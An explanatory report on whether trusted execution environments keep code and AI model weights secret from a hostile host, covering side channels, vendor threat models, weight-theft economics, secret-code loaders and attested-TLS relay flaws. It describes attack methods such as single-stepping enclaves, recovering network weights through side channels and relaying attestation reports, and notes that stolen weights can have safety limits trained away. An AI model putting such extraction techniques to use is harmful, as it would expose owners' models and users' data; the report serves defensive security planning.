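# Whether trusted execution environments keep code and AI models secret from the host

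## What an enclave protects and what the host can still observe

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates and encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. It is mainly used on rented servers, where a company may want to run a valuable program or trained AI model without revealing it to the server's owner. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, can read and change the memory of all of them, and so can anyone who controls the hypervisor. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not prevent this, because the processor needs the program unencrypted to run it. Cloud companies have traditionally relied on background checks and access audits, but Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai,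 that these controls leave the hypervisor's powers unchanged.

The owner is the party whose code or model runs on the machine and who wants it kept secret. The host is whoever controls the machine, including its operating system, hypervisor and firmware, and possibly the hardware itself. An enclave is one protected program instance inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), though people also use the word loosely for TEEs in general. In *SoK*, a survey of TEE designs, Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022) found no widely accepted definition of a TEE, and each vendor has its own word for the protected instance. The designs still have much in common, above all a way to isolate a running program and a way to prove to a remote party that the isolation is in place.

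### How the processor shuts the host out

In AMD's design, a small separate processor on the chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, which handles all traffic to the memory modules. The controller encrypts data leaving the chip and decrypts it on the way back in. Software on the main cores, including the hypervisor, cannot read the key. When the virtual machine pauses and the hypervisor takes over, the hardware also encrypts the registers, which hold the values the processor was working on. In Intel's older design, SGX, code outside the enclave that tries to read enclave memory gets a dummy value, whatever its privileges, according to Intel's page for SGX developers.

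Encryption does not stop a host from tampering with memory, because a hypervisor that cannot read a block could still save a copy and put it back later. To prevent this, AMD's current design keeps a table with the owner of every 4-kilobyte block and lets only the owner write to that block. According to the white paper that introduced the design (AMD, 2020), the goal is that a virtual machine reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error.

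The owner, sitting somewhere else, still has to know that there is a genuine enclave at the other end and that it started with the right software. That is the job of remote attestation, a signed report by the processor stating which software an enclave started with. Li, Yang and colleagues, in a later survey also titled *SoK*, describe the procedure that most TEEs share:

1. The enclave, or whoever loaded it, requests a report from a trusted component, either the hardware itself or a privileged program from the manufacturer.
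2. That component computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the enclave's initial contents, and signs it together with details of the platform. The manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
3. The owner checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one the right software would give, and only then sends anything secret, over an encrypted channel tied to a public key in the report.

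Secrets need to arrive after attestation, because the host loads the enclave and can read its initial contents. Attestation only identifies the owner's software, so the processor will sign an accurate report even if it has a vulnerability or a backdoor.

### Which TEEs cloud companies sell

Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects a single program, or part of one. The developer splits an application into a trusted part, which handles the secrets and runs inside the enclave, and an untrusted part that runs outside it. Intel advises keeping the trusted part as small as possible. According to *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025), a study of neural networks inside SGX enclaves, Intel has dropped SGX from its chips for personal computers but supports it widely on Xeon server processors.

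AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing software can run unchanged in this confidential virtual machine. However, the owner must trust the entire operating system inside the protected boundary, whereas with SGX they might have had to trust only a few thousand lines of code.

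Microsoft rents out SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX machines in its Azure cloud. The SGX machines run on third-generation Xeon chips and the TDX machines on fifth-generation ones, and Microsoft scheduled an older SGX series for retirement in June 2026. Google Cloud opened SEV-SNP to general use in June 2024 and TDX that September. Amazon's cloud also uses SEV-SNP, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024). A new deployment will therefore probably use a confidential virtual machine (SEV-SNP or TDX). Much of the research on leakage used SGX, which is older, so some of its results may not carry over.

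With any enclave, the owner of the code or model has to trust the chip maker, including its keys and firmware, instead of the cloud company's software. The firmware is substantial. Version 1.5 of the TDX module added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026).

### What the host keeps

A cloud company has to share its machines among customers, so TEE designers left it the means to do so. The host decides when an enclave runs and for how long. It can pause the enclave, resume it or shut it down for good, and no vendor promises otherwise. It delivers interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop what it is doing and attend to something else. It controls the disks and network devices. It also manages the page tables that determine where in physical memory each piece of the enclave sits. (In a confidential virtual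 machine the guest has page tables of its own, and the hypervisor controls a second set beneath them.)

Each of these powers is part of ordinary administration but also gives the host a way to observe the enclave. A side channel leaks information through a program's behaviour, such as its timing or memory use, rather than through its output.

The simplest case is observing which pages of memory the enclave uses. A page is a block of memory, usually 4 kilobytes. The host can mark a page as unavailable, and when the enclave next needs it, the processor interrupts the program and notifies the host. The host learns which page the program needed but not what is on it. Spielman and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on SGX, cite attacks of this kind that extracted text, images and full cryptographic keys. Because the processor stores recent page lookups, the host sees the first visit to a page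 but misses the repeats. It therefore can't tell whether a short loop that stays within one page of code and one page of data has run ten times or a thousand.

Single-stepping removes the blind spot. The host interrupts the enclave after every instruction and checks which pages the program touched, so it can count the rounds of the loop. The public research tool SGX-Step does this reliably on SGX, as Intel has acknowledged. In *On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments* (2022), the first study of whether enclaves keep code secret, Puddu, Schneider and colleagues report that AMD's SEV allows the same kind of observation. Intel built countermeasures into TDX. After researchers got past them, Intel strengthened them in module version 1.5.06, which stopped every single-stepping attack then known. *TDXploit*, by Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, then presented new techniques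 for single-stepping TDX, so an owner would be unwise to count on TDX being immune.

Timing is the third source. Some instructions take longer than others, and a host that steps through a program can measure how long each one took. The measurements are noisy, though, and different instructions often take about the same time. In an example from Puddu and colleagues, an instruction that only reads a value from memory is nearly indistinguishable by timing from one that also adds the value to something.

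A host that combines the three learns roughly how long each enclave instruction took, which page the instruction came from, and which data pages it read or wrote. By watching the processor's shared cache, the host can often narrow a memory access from a page to a 64-byte line. Instructions that never run leave no trace, so the host cannot observe a branch of the program that the inputs never trigger.

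### Why code and data leak differently

The processor encrypts both code and data in memory, so the host can read neither there. The enclave protects them differently once the program runs.

An enclave hides data from the host except where the program's behaviour depends on the data's value. Suppose an enclave adds two secret numbers. The host can tell that one instruction ran, roughly how long it took and that it read memory. It would observe the same thing if the numbers were different, so it learns nothing about them. But if the program then calls a function on another page only when the sum is negative, the host sees whether the program visits that page and so learns the sign.

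Programmers can reduce these leaks by writing constant-time code, which cryptographers have used for years. AMD's side-channel guidance (2026) gives the example of a comparison that stops at the first byte that does not match, so that its duration reveals how much of a guess was right. A constant-time version compares every byte every time. Similarly, a program that looks up a table entry at a secret position reveals that position, unless it reads the whole table and keeps only the entry it needs. Writing such code takes care, because compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine instructions, sometimes optimise the protection away. On certain processors, even a single arithmetic instruction takes longer for some extremely small numbers than for others.

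The weights of a neural network, the numbers it learned in training, are data in this sense. The program mostly multiplies by them, which helps keep them secret. But some functions in common software libraries take different paths for different inputs, and Spielman and colleagues used this to recover all the first-layer weights of a small network in an SGX enclave.

Making secret code constant-time stops the data from affecting the timings and page visits that the host observes, but these still depend on the instructions themselves, so the sequence of operations stays as visible as before. The host may still fail to work out what the operations are, because many instructions produce the same observation. How often it succeeds depends heavily on how the code runs. Puddu and colleagues found that machine instructions run directly by the processor leaked little, while code interpreted by another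 program inside the enclave leaked most of its instructions.

### What the vendors exclude

Sales pages don't distinguish between what an enclave protects and what the host can still observe. Microsoft, for example, advertises that "code and data remain secure during processing" on its SEV-SNP machines. Chip makers are more careful in their technical documents, which are a better source for anyone who owns the code or model.

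On its SGX page, Intel offers to protect "select code and data from disclosure or modification". But it also states that SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks or reverse engineering", and leaves developers to guard against both. Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions without its source code, so this exclusion covers a large part of the threat to anyone whose secret is the program.

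AMD's white paper states that SEV-SNP does not protect against fingerprinting, which means trying to find out what code a virtual machine is running from its memory access patterns or from the processor's performance counters. AMD's reason is that "typically the most sensitive information is the data itself", and its example of what fingerprinting might reveal is the version number of a database product. That reasoning suits a hospital running commercial database software, but not a firm whose most valuable secret is its trading algorithm. The paper dates from January 2020, and AMD said it might add more protection later. According to AMD's *SNPeek* bulletin, its Zen 5 processors introduced features that address leakage through the performance counters and through the host's view of the encrypted memory, where repeated values could show up as repeated ciphertext. The host still controls page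 tables and interrupts.

The vendors kept their position in 2026, when *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed how a malicious host could trace the memory accesses of TDX virtual machines. In its *TDXRay* announcement (2026), Intel described the attack as relying on "architecturally permitted observation" and said that software inside the TEE could prevent it by following Intel's best practices. AMD, whose products the paper did not target, classed the techniques as "already known, documented, and out-of-scope behaviors" in its *TDXRay* bulletin (2026) and recommended constant-time algorithms. Hornetz and colleagues object that this shifts the burden to application developers who lack practical tools even to measure what their programs leak.

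That complaint seems fair for data, but the problem is harder for code. The guidance Intel refers to, its *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019), tells programmers to keep the flow of execution and the pattern of memory access the same whatever the secret input. A developer could follow this guidance exactly and still do nothing to hide the program itself.

Physical access is the other large exclusion. AMD's threat model covers someone who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, but not attacks on the memory connection of a running machine. AMD has declined to release fixes for one such attack, saying it falls outside that model. Researchers have since used this kind of access to read protected memory outright. Asad and colleagues observe that the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building, so SEV-SNP customers who don't trust their cloud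 provider's software still have to trust the provider with the hardware.

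## Deciding what must stay secret and from whom

How much these exclusions matter depends on what the owner has to hide and who runs the machine. A company that rents an enclave to run a freely downloadable model on confidential patient records needs to keep only the records secret. Other owners may have up to three secrets: their algorithms and the code implementing them, the model's architecture (its layers, their sizes and their functions), and its weights.

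### What a leak of each asset costs

The weights are usually the most expensive to lose. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) argued that they embody all the computing power, data and improvements in method that go into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival reproducing the weights has to pay for all of that again, while a thief needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can also remove the model's safety limits with a small amount of further training, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with security experts.

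Smaller models are worth stealing too. Spielman and colleagues give the examples of an automated trading system, a service that charges for each use, and a spam filter, whose weights would help a spammer write messages that get past it.

Side channels often leak a model piecemeal, so an owner needs to know how useful a fraction of the weights would be to a thief. A thief can round each weight to 4 bits and still have a model that works decently. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", so even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. For a one-terabyte model that stores each weight in 16 bits, a quarter of a 4-bit copy is roughly 60 gigabytes. RAND advised owners to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. It doubted that 1% of the weights would be much use, but warned that this could change.

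An enclave does not protect information that a model reveals through its answers. Any paying customer can attempt distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the original's answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem even for hardware much stronger than today's TEEs.

The architecture is a far smaller secret. RAND noted that an engineer could memorize it, that many employees need to know it, and that a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. Many owners use a published design, so they have no architecture to hide. If the design is unusual, a leak removes whatever advantage it gives the owner. The leak also makes the weights easier to steal, because the attack by Spielman and colleagues requires knowing the number of neurons in each layer and the functions they use.

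Algorithms are hard to value because a good idea may be only a few lines long. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A secret technique that halves the computing power needed is therefore worth about eight months of the whole field's average progress. Partial leaks are much more dangerous for algorithms than for weights, since the leaked fragment may contain the whole idea. An enclave protects only the copy inside it, while the same idea also exists in documents, chat messages and the memories of staff. The experts consulted for the follow-up rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

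### How long the secret keeps its value

The obvious comparison for a general-purpose language model is with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far behind each major open-weight release is by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Four prominent releases were between 71 and 175 days behind when they came out. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

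By this measure, the weights of a leading general-purpose model are worth stealing for three to six months, after which a thief could download something about as good for free. The figure is rough because two models with the same score may differ a lot at a particular task. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make an unreleased model's lead longer.

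The comparison does not hold for specialised models. Nobody will soon publish an equivalent of a model trained on one company's private records, so its weights are worth keeping secret until a competitor collects similar data. A spam filter's weights remain useful to spammers for as long as the filter is running, however outdated it is.

### Which host to plan for

The least powerful host worth planning for controls the operating system or the hypervisor. This could be a dishonest administrator, or an intruder who has broken into the cloud company's systems. It is also the attacker in the main published studies of code and weight leakage. One of these is *Lost in the Pages*, in which Berthilsson and Gehrmann (2025), of Lund University, recovered WebAssembly code from an AMD SEV-SNP machine. (WebAssembly is a bytecode, an intermediate form of a program that another program, the runtime, interprets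 or translates.) The studies differ in what else they allow the attacker:

| Study | Secret | What the attacker controls | What else the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddu and colleagues | Code | Operating system (SGX) or hypervisor (SEV) | A copy of the public program that loads the secret code; one observed run; no choice of inputs |
| Berthilsson and Gehrmann | Code | Hypervisor (SEV-SNP) | Knowledge of which runtime is in use; an identical machine on which to study it beforehand |
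| Spielman and colleagues | Weights | Operating system (SGX) | The source code and architecture; free choice of inputs over many runs |

An owner should check which of these assumptions fits their deployment. Puddu and colleagues reasoned that a host could not realistically restart the enclave many times to average out noise, or compare runs whose inputs might make the program take different paths. That is fair for a job the owner runs once on their own data. But a model that answers the public's questions runs the same code thousands of times, and anyone at the cloud company can open an account and choose the inputs. For that kind of service, the realistic assumptions are those of Spielman and colleagues, which are more generous to the attacker.

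The host may also control the firmware, which starts the machine and configures its processor and memory before the operating system loads. A server's owner normally has this control. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator supplies both the host firmware and the hypervisor. (The chip maker's own firmware, which enforces the TEE, is separate.) None of the three studies requires this much control, but a code or model owner who distrusts the cloud company itself, and not just some of its staff, should assume that the host has it. That owner should check the platform details in the attestation report as well as the software measurement.

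The most powerful host can physically open the machine, whether that host is a data centre technician or a customer who keeps the server in their own building. Berthilsson and Gehrmann cite an early example, in which researchers attached hardware to the memory connection of an SGX machine and worked out the text of documents from the addresses the enclave read. Spielman and colleagues exclude attacks that measure a chip's power use or radiation, reasoning that data centres guard their machines closely. That is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, but not if the attacker runs the data centre.

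The host's resources matter as well as its access. RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and a state can do far more with the same physical access than a technician can. *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023), from the security website defuse.ca, suggests as a rule of thumb that a TEE is useful when finding and exploiting a flaw would cost more than the secret is worth to the attacker. It also argues that no TEE can be safe against a well-funded attacker with physical access, because the processor must hold the data unencrypted somewhere to work on it.

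The same analysis advises developers to expect new flaws in SGX, and to assume that each could leave enclaves exposed for 6 to 12 months while the manufacturer prepares a fix. The analysis was written in 2023, after several flaws had each broken SGX completely. If its estimate is still about right, a leading language model could lose its whole advantage before the fix arrives, so its owner should decide in advance whether to withdraw the model when someone announces a flaw.

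### Whether secret code is worth having

Researchers disagree about whether owners should try to hide their code. Spielman and colleagues assume that the attacker has the source code, which is normal with SGX. They say that hiding the code adds only "security through obscurity", because the attacker merely has to reverse-engineer the program first.

Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even when the attacker knows everything except the key, since methods tend to leak and a key is much easier to replace. Likewise, if a model's weights are safe only while nobody knows how the program handles them, one employee who leaks those details can undo the protection. Much of the code in a typical deployment also comes from public libraries such as TensorFlow, and Spielman and colleagues exploited weaknesses in such code. Money would be better spent on fixing these weaknesses than on hiding the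 code.

Berthilsson and Gehrmann argue that algorithms and program logic are sensitive data in their own right because intellectual property is now "a massive financial investment". On this view, the code is what an attacker would want to steal, and keeping it secret is no more "obscurity" than keeping model weights secret. Writing the code to run in constant time would not hide it.

Both arguments seem right to me as far as they go, because they concern different uses of secrecy.

 

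To find out which one applies, an owner can ask whether they would lose anything if the code became public while the weights stayed secret. If they would lose nothing, hiding the code adds at most a small obstacle for someone trying to steal the weights, and the owner can publish it and let outsiders look for leaks. If they would lose a lot, they have to protect the code as seriously as the weights, and Puddu and colleagues' findings about interpreted code apply to them directly.

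Owners in the latter position should read suppliers' promises closely. In November 2022 Puddu and colleagues reported their results to four providers of enclave software that promised code confidentiality. Scone was working on a fix and Enarx was researching one. Edgeless acknowledged the paper and took no further steps. Veracruz replied that its attacker model excluded side channels, but it was working to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

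### What security bodies ask of TEEs for weights

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that later documents use, with five security levels matched to its five classes of attacker. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. For that level, RAND called for confidential computing (the industry's name for running software in TEEs), but only "when available". The experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. They disagreed about much else at the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND considered level 5, protection against the top priorities of the most capable states, impossible at the time.

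Later RAND work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gives algorithms a separate scale and suggests that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its algorithms at level 2. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for purpose-built level 5 facilities, with strictly partitioned systems and one-way data links.

In the 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, but did not include it among the ten most cost-effective. The agenda is optimistic about commercial uses and foresees companies running closed models on customers' own servers while keeping control of the weights. But it warns that TEEs "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". To address this, it proposes a secure weight module, ranked eighth, which is a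 tamper-resistant device that stores the weights, does all the computation inside and accepts only a few fixed commands. The complete device is probably several years from production.

In the non-profit SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for AI chips that protect the weights even if someone compromises the host, intercepts the traffic between chips, or physically attacks the hardware. They also want the machines kept in guarded facilities with no connection to outside networks.

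These recommendations are not fully independent. Two of RAND's 2024 authors also worked on the 2026 agenda, and the SL5 Task Force took its scale from RAND and thanks several of the agenda's authors. Still, in all of them a TEE is one layer among several, and none suggests that today's TEEs would be enough against a capable state with physical access. Most owners face weaker attackers and can reasonably expect more from a TEE.

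### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a model that estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. Insurers send in photographs over the internet and pay for each estimate. The model's architecture comes from a published paper. The company trained the model on ten years of its own repair records and wrote its own method for combining several photographs of the same car. It rents confidential virtual machines from a large cloud company.

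| Asset | Cost of a leak | Shelf life | Would a partial leak help? | Attacker to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rival could sell the same service without the records | Years, until a rival has similar records | Only if it covers most of the model, though a rounded copy would do | Host with hypervisor and firmware control that can also send its own photographs |
| Method for combining photographs | Rivals could improve their own models | Perhaps a year or two | Yes, the main step is enough | The same host |
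| Architecture | Nothing, since it is public | None | No | Nobody |

The company assumes that the host can choose inputs, because anyone at the cloud provider could pose as an insurer. It leaves physical access out of its threat model because it judges that a large cloud provider would lose far more from a scandal than it could earn from estimating car repairs. The company accepts the remaining risk of a technician acting alone.

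Suppose a large insurer asks to run the model in its own building. The insurer would save money on every estimate if it had a copy, and it could open the machine whenever it liked. The assets are the same, but the company now has to plan for physical access, which the makers of its TEE exclude from their threat model. The company could refuse, or charge enough for the licence to cover the loss of the model.

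## Delivering secret code to an enclave

If the company in the example above built its method for combining photographs into an enclave and sent the file to the cloud, the host could read the method when loading the file. Encrypting the file does not solve this, because the enclave would need the decryption key, and the host could also read a key included in the file.

Before TEEs, software companies that wanted to keep code secret relied on obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it still works but is hard to follow. In *TEEshift*, Lazard, Götzfried and colleagues (2018) regard obfuscation as a way to delay attackers, who eventually overcome it. With an enclave, the owner can send the secret once the enclave is running.

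### The loading procedure

Most systems that promise to hide code work in much the same way, according to Puddu and colleagues:

1. The host starts a small enclave, the loader, which contains no secrets. Often the loader comes from the supplier of the enclave software and is public. This step proves nothing yet.
2. The owner asks for an attestation report and sends a random number that the report must include. A valid report proves that a genuine processor started exactly this loader, and that the report is new. It proves nothing about software that the loader brings in afterwards.
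3. The owner opens an encrypted channel to the loader, using a public key that the report contains. Only someone with the matching private key can read what the owner sends, so this step is as good as the enclave's ability to keep that key.
4. The owner sends the code through the channel, or sends a key that unlocks an encrypted copy already on the host's machine. Sending only a key is more practical for large files such as model weights.
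5. The loader runs the code. If it is native code, the loader copies it into memory and jumps to its first instruction. If it is bytecode, a runtime inside the enclave interprets or translates it.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system that Meta built to run AI on WhatsApp messages inside enclaves. Before the audit, the system's reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and keys and gone on impersonating it indefinitely.

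The processor measures a loader when it starts, so a loader that accepts any program has the same measurement whichever program it then runs, including one supplied by the host. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated attacks on several enclave frameworks that reuse an enclave in this way. The owner therefore needs a loader that ties each report to a single session and never lets a loaded program request a report that looks like the loader's own.

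Even when every step works, the host learns a good deal. It can read the whole loader, so it knows which runtime will process the code. It also sees when the owner sends data and how many bytes, which reveals the program's approximate size and when the owner updates it. The owner can hide the size by padding the file with meaningless data. The host can also watch the code run, as it can with any enclave.

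### Designs for hiding code

Five published designs follow this procedure with different ideas about how much of the program to hide.

| Design | What it hides | What the owner must trust besides the chip maker | State of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC3 (2015) | The functions of a large data-analysis job, and the data | A small amount of public code that exchanges keys | Research prototype, run on an emulator |
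| SgxElide (2018) | The developer's own functions inside an SGX enclave | Public code in the enclave that restores the functions | Research prototype |
| TEEshift (2018) | Functions that the developer picks from a finished program | Google's Asylo framework and a licence server | Research prototype, run on simulated enclaves |
| Early Private Mode (2019) | The owner's secret program | A deliberately minimal loader | Research prototype |
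| Intel's Protected Code Loader | Most of the enclave's file | A second enclave that obtains the key | Distributed with Intel's SGX development kit for Linux |

Microsoft researchers designed VC3 for MapReduce, which splits a large computation across many machines. The user encrypts the functions that perform the computation, and the enclave decrypts them after a key exchange. Lazard and colleagues object that VC3 ran on Intel's emulator and did not account for the complexity of remote attestation in practice.

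SgxElide blanks out the secret functions in the file that the developer ships, and the running enclave restores them. To rewrite its own code, the enclave needs memory that is both writable and executable. The first version of SGX could not change a page's permissions after the enclave started, so the memory stayed writable and executable, which makes ordinary programming errors easier to exploit.

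TEEshift works on compiled programs. The developer lists the functions to hide, and the tool encrypts them and redirects every call to them into an enclave. The first time the program starts, the enclave attests to the developer's licence server and receives the key. The enclave then seals the key, storing it encrypted so that only the same machine can recover it. After that, customers can run the program without connecting again, but a developer who later wants to withdraw it has no obvious way to take back the key.

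Lazard and colleagues tested TEEshift on Teeworlds, an open-source shooting game, and found that each call to a hidden function took about half a millisecond longer. A game that draws 60 frames a second has about 17 milliseconds for each frame, so about 33 such calls would use up all of that time. They therefore hid functions that the game rarely calls, such as one that adds an entry to the list of game servers. Asylo did not yet support real TEEs, so the measurement leaves out any delay the hardware would add. The rest of the program runs outside the enclave, so the host can see each hidden function's inputs and outputs, which may be enough to work out what a simple function does.

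Early Private Mode comes from *Managing confidentiality leaks through private algorithms on Software Guard eXtensions (SGX) enclaves* (2019), which criticises earlier frameworks for handling secret code with ordinary third-party software inside the enclave. Such software was not designed to resist a hostile host, and it leaves traces in memory that can reveal the algorithm. The paper proposes a loader small enough to check thoroughly. The argument still applies to confidential virtual machines, where the trusted software includes a whole operating system.

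Intel's loader encrypts most of the enclave's file when the developer builds it. A separate enclave, which the developer also has to write, fetches the decryption key after attestation and seals it for the main enclave.

An owner who adopts one of the four research prototypes should expect to maintain it alone. Anyone considering Intel's loader should check that the current development kit still includes it. Owners who rent confidential virtual machines usually need none of these five tools, since they can encrypt a disk volume and release its key after attestation.

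### Secrecy for the owner and proof for the user

The insurers in the example may also want proof that the program does not keep their photographs, which may show number plates and people's homes. Attestation can help them only if they know what the measured program does. If the company uses a secret-code loader, the attestation report identifies the loader, and the insurers learn nothing about the program that handles their photographs.

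The Early Private Mode paper calls an asset "strongly public" if anyone can inspect it and attestation can confirm that it is the one in use, and "strongly private" if a security mechanism hides it even from a malicious cloud operator. A program cannot be both, so the owner has to decide which parts to make public and which to keep private.

Apple made public the code for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's own servers. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Apple publishes every production build to a public log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. Meta promised to publish components of the WhatsApp system for outside researchers.

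For many AI models, a fairly good solution is to publish the code and keep only the weights secret. Users can then inspect the code, which determines where their data goes. The enclave receives the weights later, as data, and the code only calculates with them. Bad weights can produce bad answers, but they cannot send users' data anywhere by themselves if the code treats the weights file strictly as numbers and the model cannot use tools that reach the network. If users also want to verify which model answered them, the code must include a hash of the weights in the attestation report.

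This approach makes any secret in the code public. The car-repair company could use it to protect its weights, but not its method for combining photographs.

If the code has to stay secret, a public program can confine it. Ryoan, a research system for SGX, puts the secret program in a sandbox that limits what it can do with the user's data, so users only have to inspect the sandbox. The owner could also let an outside auditor read the code in confidence and publish its measurement. Users then depend on the auditor, who may miss things. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, reports that Trail of Bits found the missing random value in Meta's system but not the relay attack described below.

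### Attested connections that end at the wrong machine

The loading procedure depends on the owner's channel ending inside the enclave that produced the report. Systems usually build the channel with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. A website proves its identity with a certificate that ties its key to its domain name. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) point out in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that in two versions of attested TLS, one from Intel and one proposed as an internet standard, the server sends its attestation report instead of a certificate. The owner learns what software is at the other end but not whose server it is.

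In a diversion attack, an attacker who controls the network exploits this by sending the connection to a different machine that runs the same software. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organisation owns a machine, diversion is a threat only if the attacker can physically attack the substitute machine. Otherwise, its enclave protects the secret as well as the intended one would have.

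CVE-2026-33697, the most widely reported flaw in attested TLS, is a relay attack, in which the attacker shows the owner a valid report from another machine. Some news coverage, including SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), treated the two as the same flaw, but they have different remedies. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' data inside confidential virtual machines, on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must extract the enclave's temporary TLS key and intercept the owner's connection.

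The underlying problem is that, in the affected designs, the enclave sends its report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The keys that will encrypt the owner's code do not exist yet, so the report cannot refer to them. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used an automated protocol checker to test seven ways of tying the report to the connection and found that none prevented relay attacks. They conclude that a report sent during the handshake can at best be tied to the keys that protect the handshake itself, and they recommend attesting after it has finished.

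Suppliers responded in different ways, according to a timeline by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a working document for the body that sets internet standards:

- Cocos AI acknowledged the flaw. Its developers, Miladinovic and colleagues, stress that the attacker must first break the enclave's memory isolation, but agree that a protocol should not depend on that alone. They plan to tie the report to the handshake keys and then to look into attesting afterwards. In August 2026 Cocos AI disclosed two further flaws. One was that on AMD machines its software could accept a report in which the field meant to tie it to the connection was empty.
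- Edgeless Systems published an advisory for its product Contrast in July 2026.
- Privasys, a smaller supplier, archived its affected code in September and moved to attesting after the handshake.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, archived its own implementation in July.
- Meta changed its design, but Sardar and colleagues still consider the new version vulnerable.

The Contrast flaw is the most instructive for someone delivering a secret. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that Contrast accepted any valid report with the right measurements and firmware versions, whichever machine had produced it. An attacker who could intercept the connection therefore needed to break only one TEE machine, and could buy that machine themselves, so the cloud company's guards would not prevent the attack.

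Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because the flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity while several hardware attacks scored lower. The comparison is not very convincing, because two of the physical attacks on their list have no score and chip makers exclude physical access from their threat models. Someone who can extract a TLS key from an enclave can probably extract other secrets too. But the researchers are right that attestation added little protection in these designs once the key had leaked.

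Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the fault lies in one way of building the connection, and that the hardware and attestation are sound. Van Lare, an executive at Anjuna, which sells enclave software, recommends attesting the enclave first, releasing a secret to it, and then building the connection from that secret. This removes the timing problem. Van Lare also claims that if an attacker diverts the connection to another machine, that machine would never receive the secret because it could not attest. This claim is too strong, since the other machine in a diversion attack is a genuine TEE running the right software and can therefore attest.

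The code's owner therefore needs to check which machine produced the report as well as what it runs. AMD's reports include an identifier for the chip, so the owner can accept reports only from chips on a list. Getting a trustworthy list is harder, and participants in the standards discussions have raised this as an open question. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation that owns the machine vouch for it. This works well when the code's owner trusts the cloud company's buildings but not every machine on the internet, but it doesn't protect a code owner whose adversary is the organisation itself.

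### Key release and the Weight Custody Manifest

Key release means handing over a decryption key only after checking attestation. In Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, the model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key and a policy to a key broker, which is a program running in its own confidential virtual machine. The broker releases the key only to a workload that proves it is running the approved program and version inside a TEE. The same program with different settings gets no key, because a harmless-looking option might write the weights to a log.

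Confidential AI's engineers found that ordinary attestation could not distinguish between the containers (packaged programs) that their system runs inside one confidential virtual machine. The attestation report covers what the machine started with, so two containers on it present the same report. A broker that relied on the report alone would have given one container another's secrets, so the engineers had to add a separate identity for each workload.

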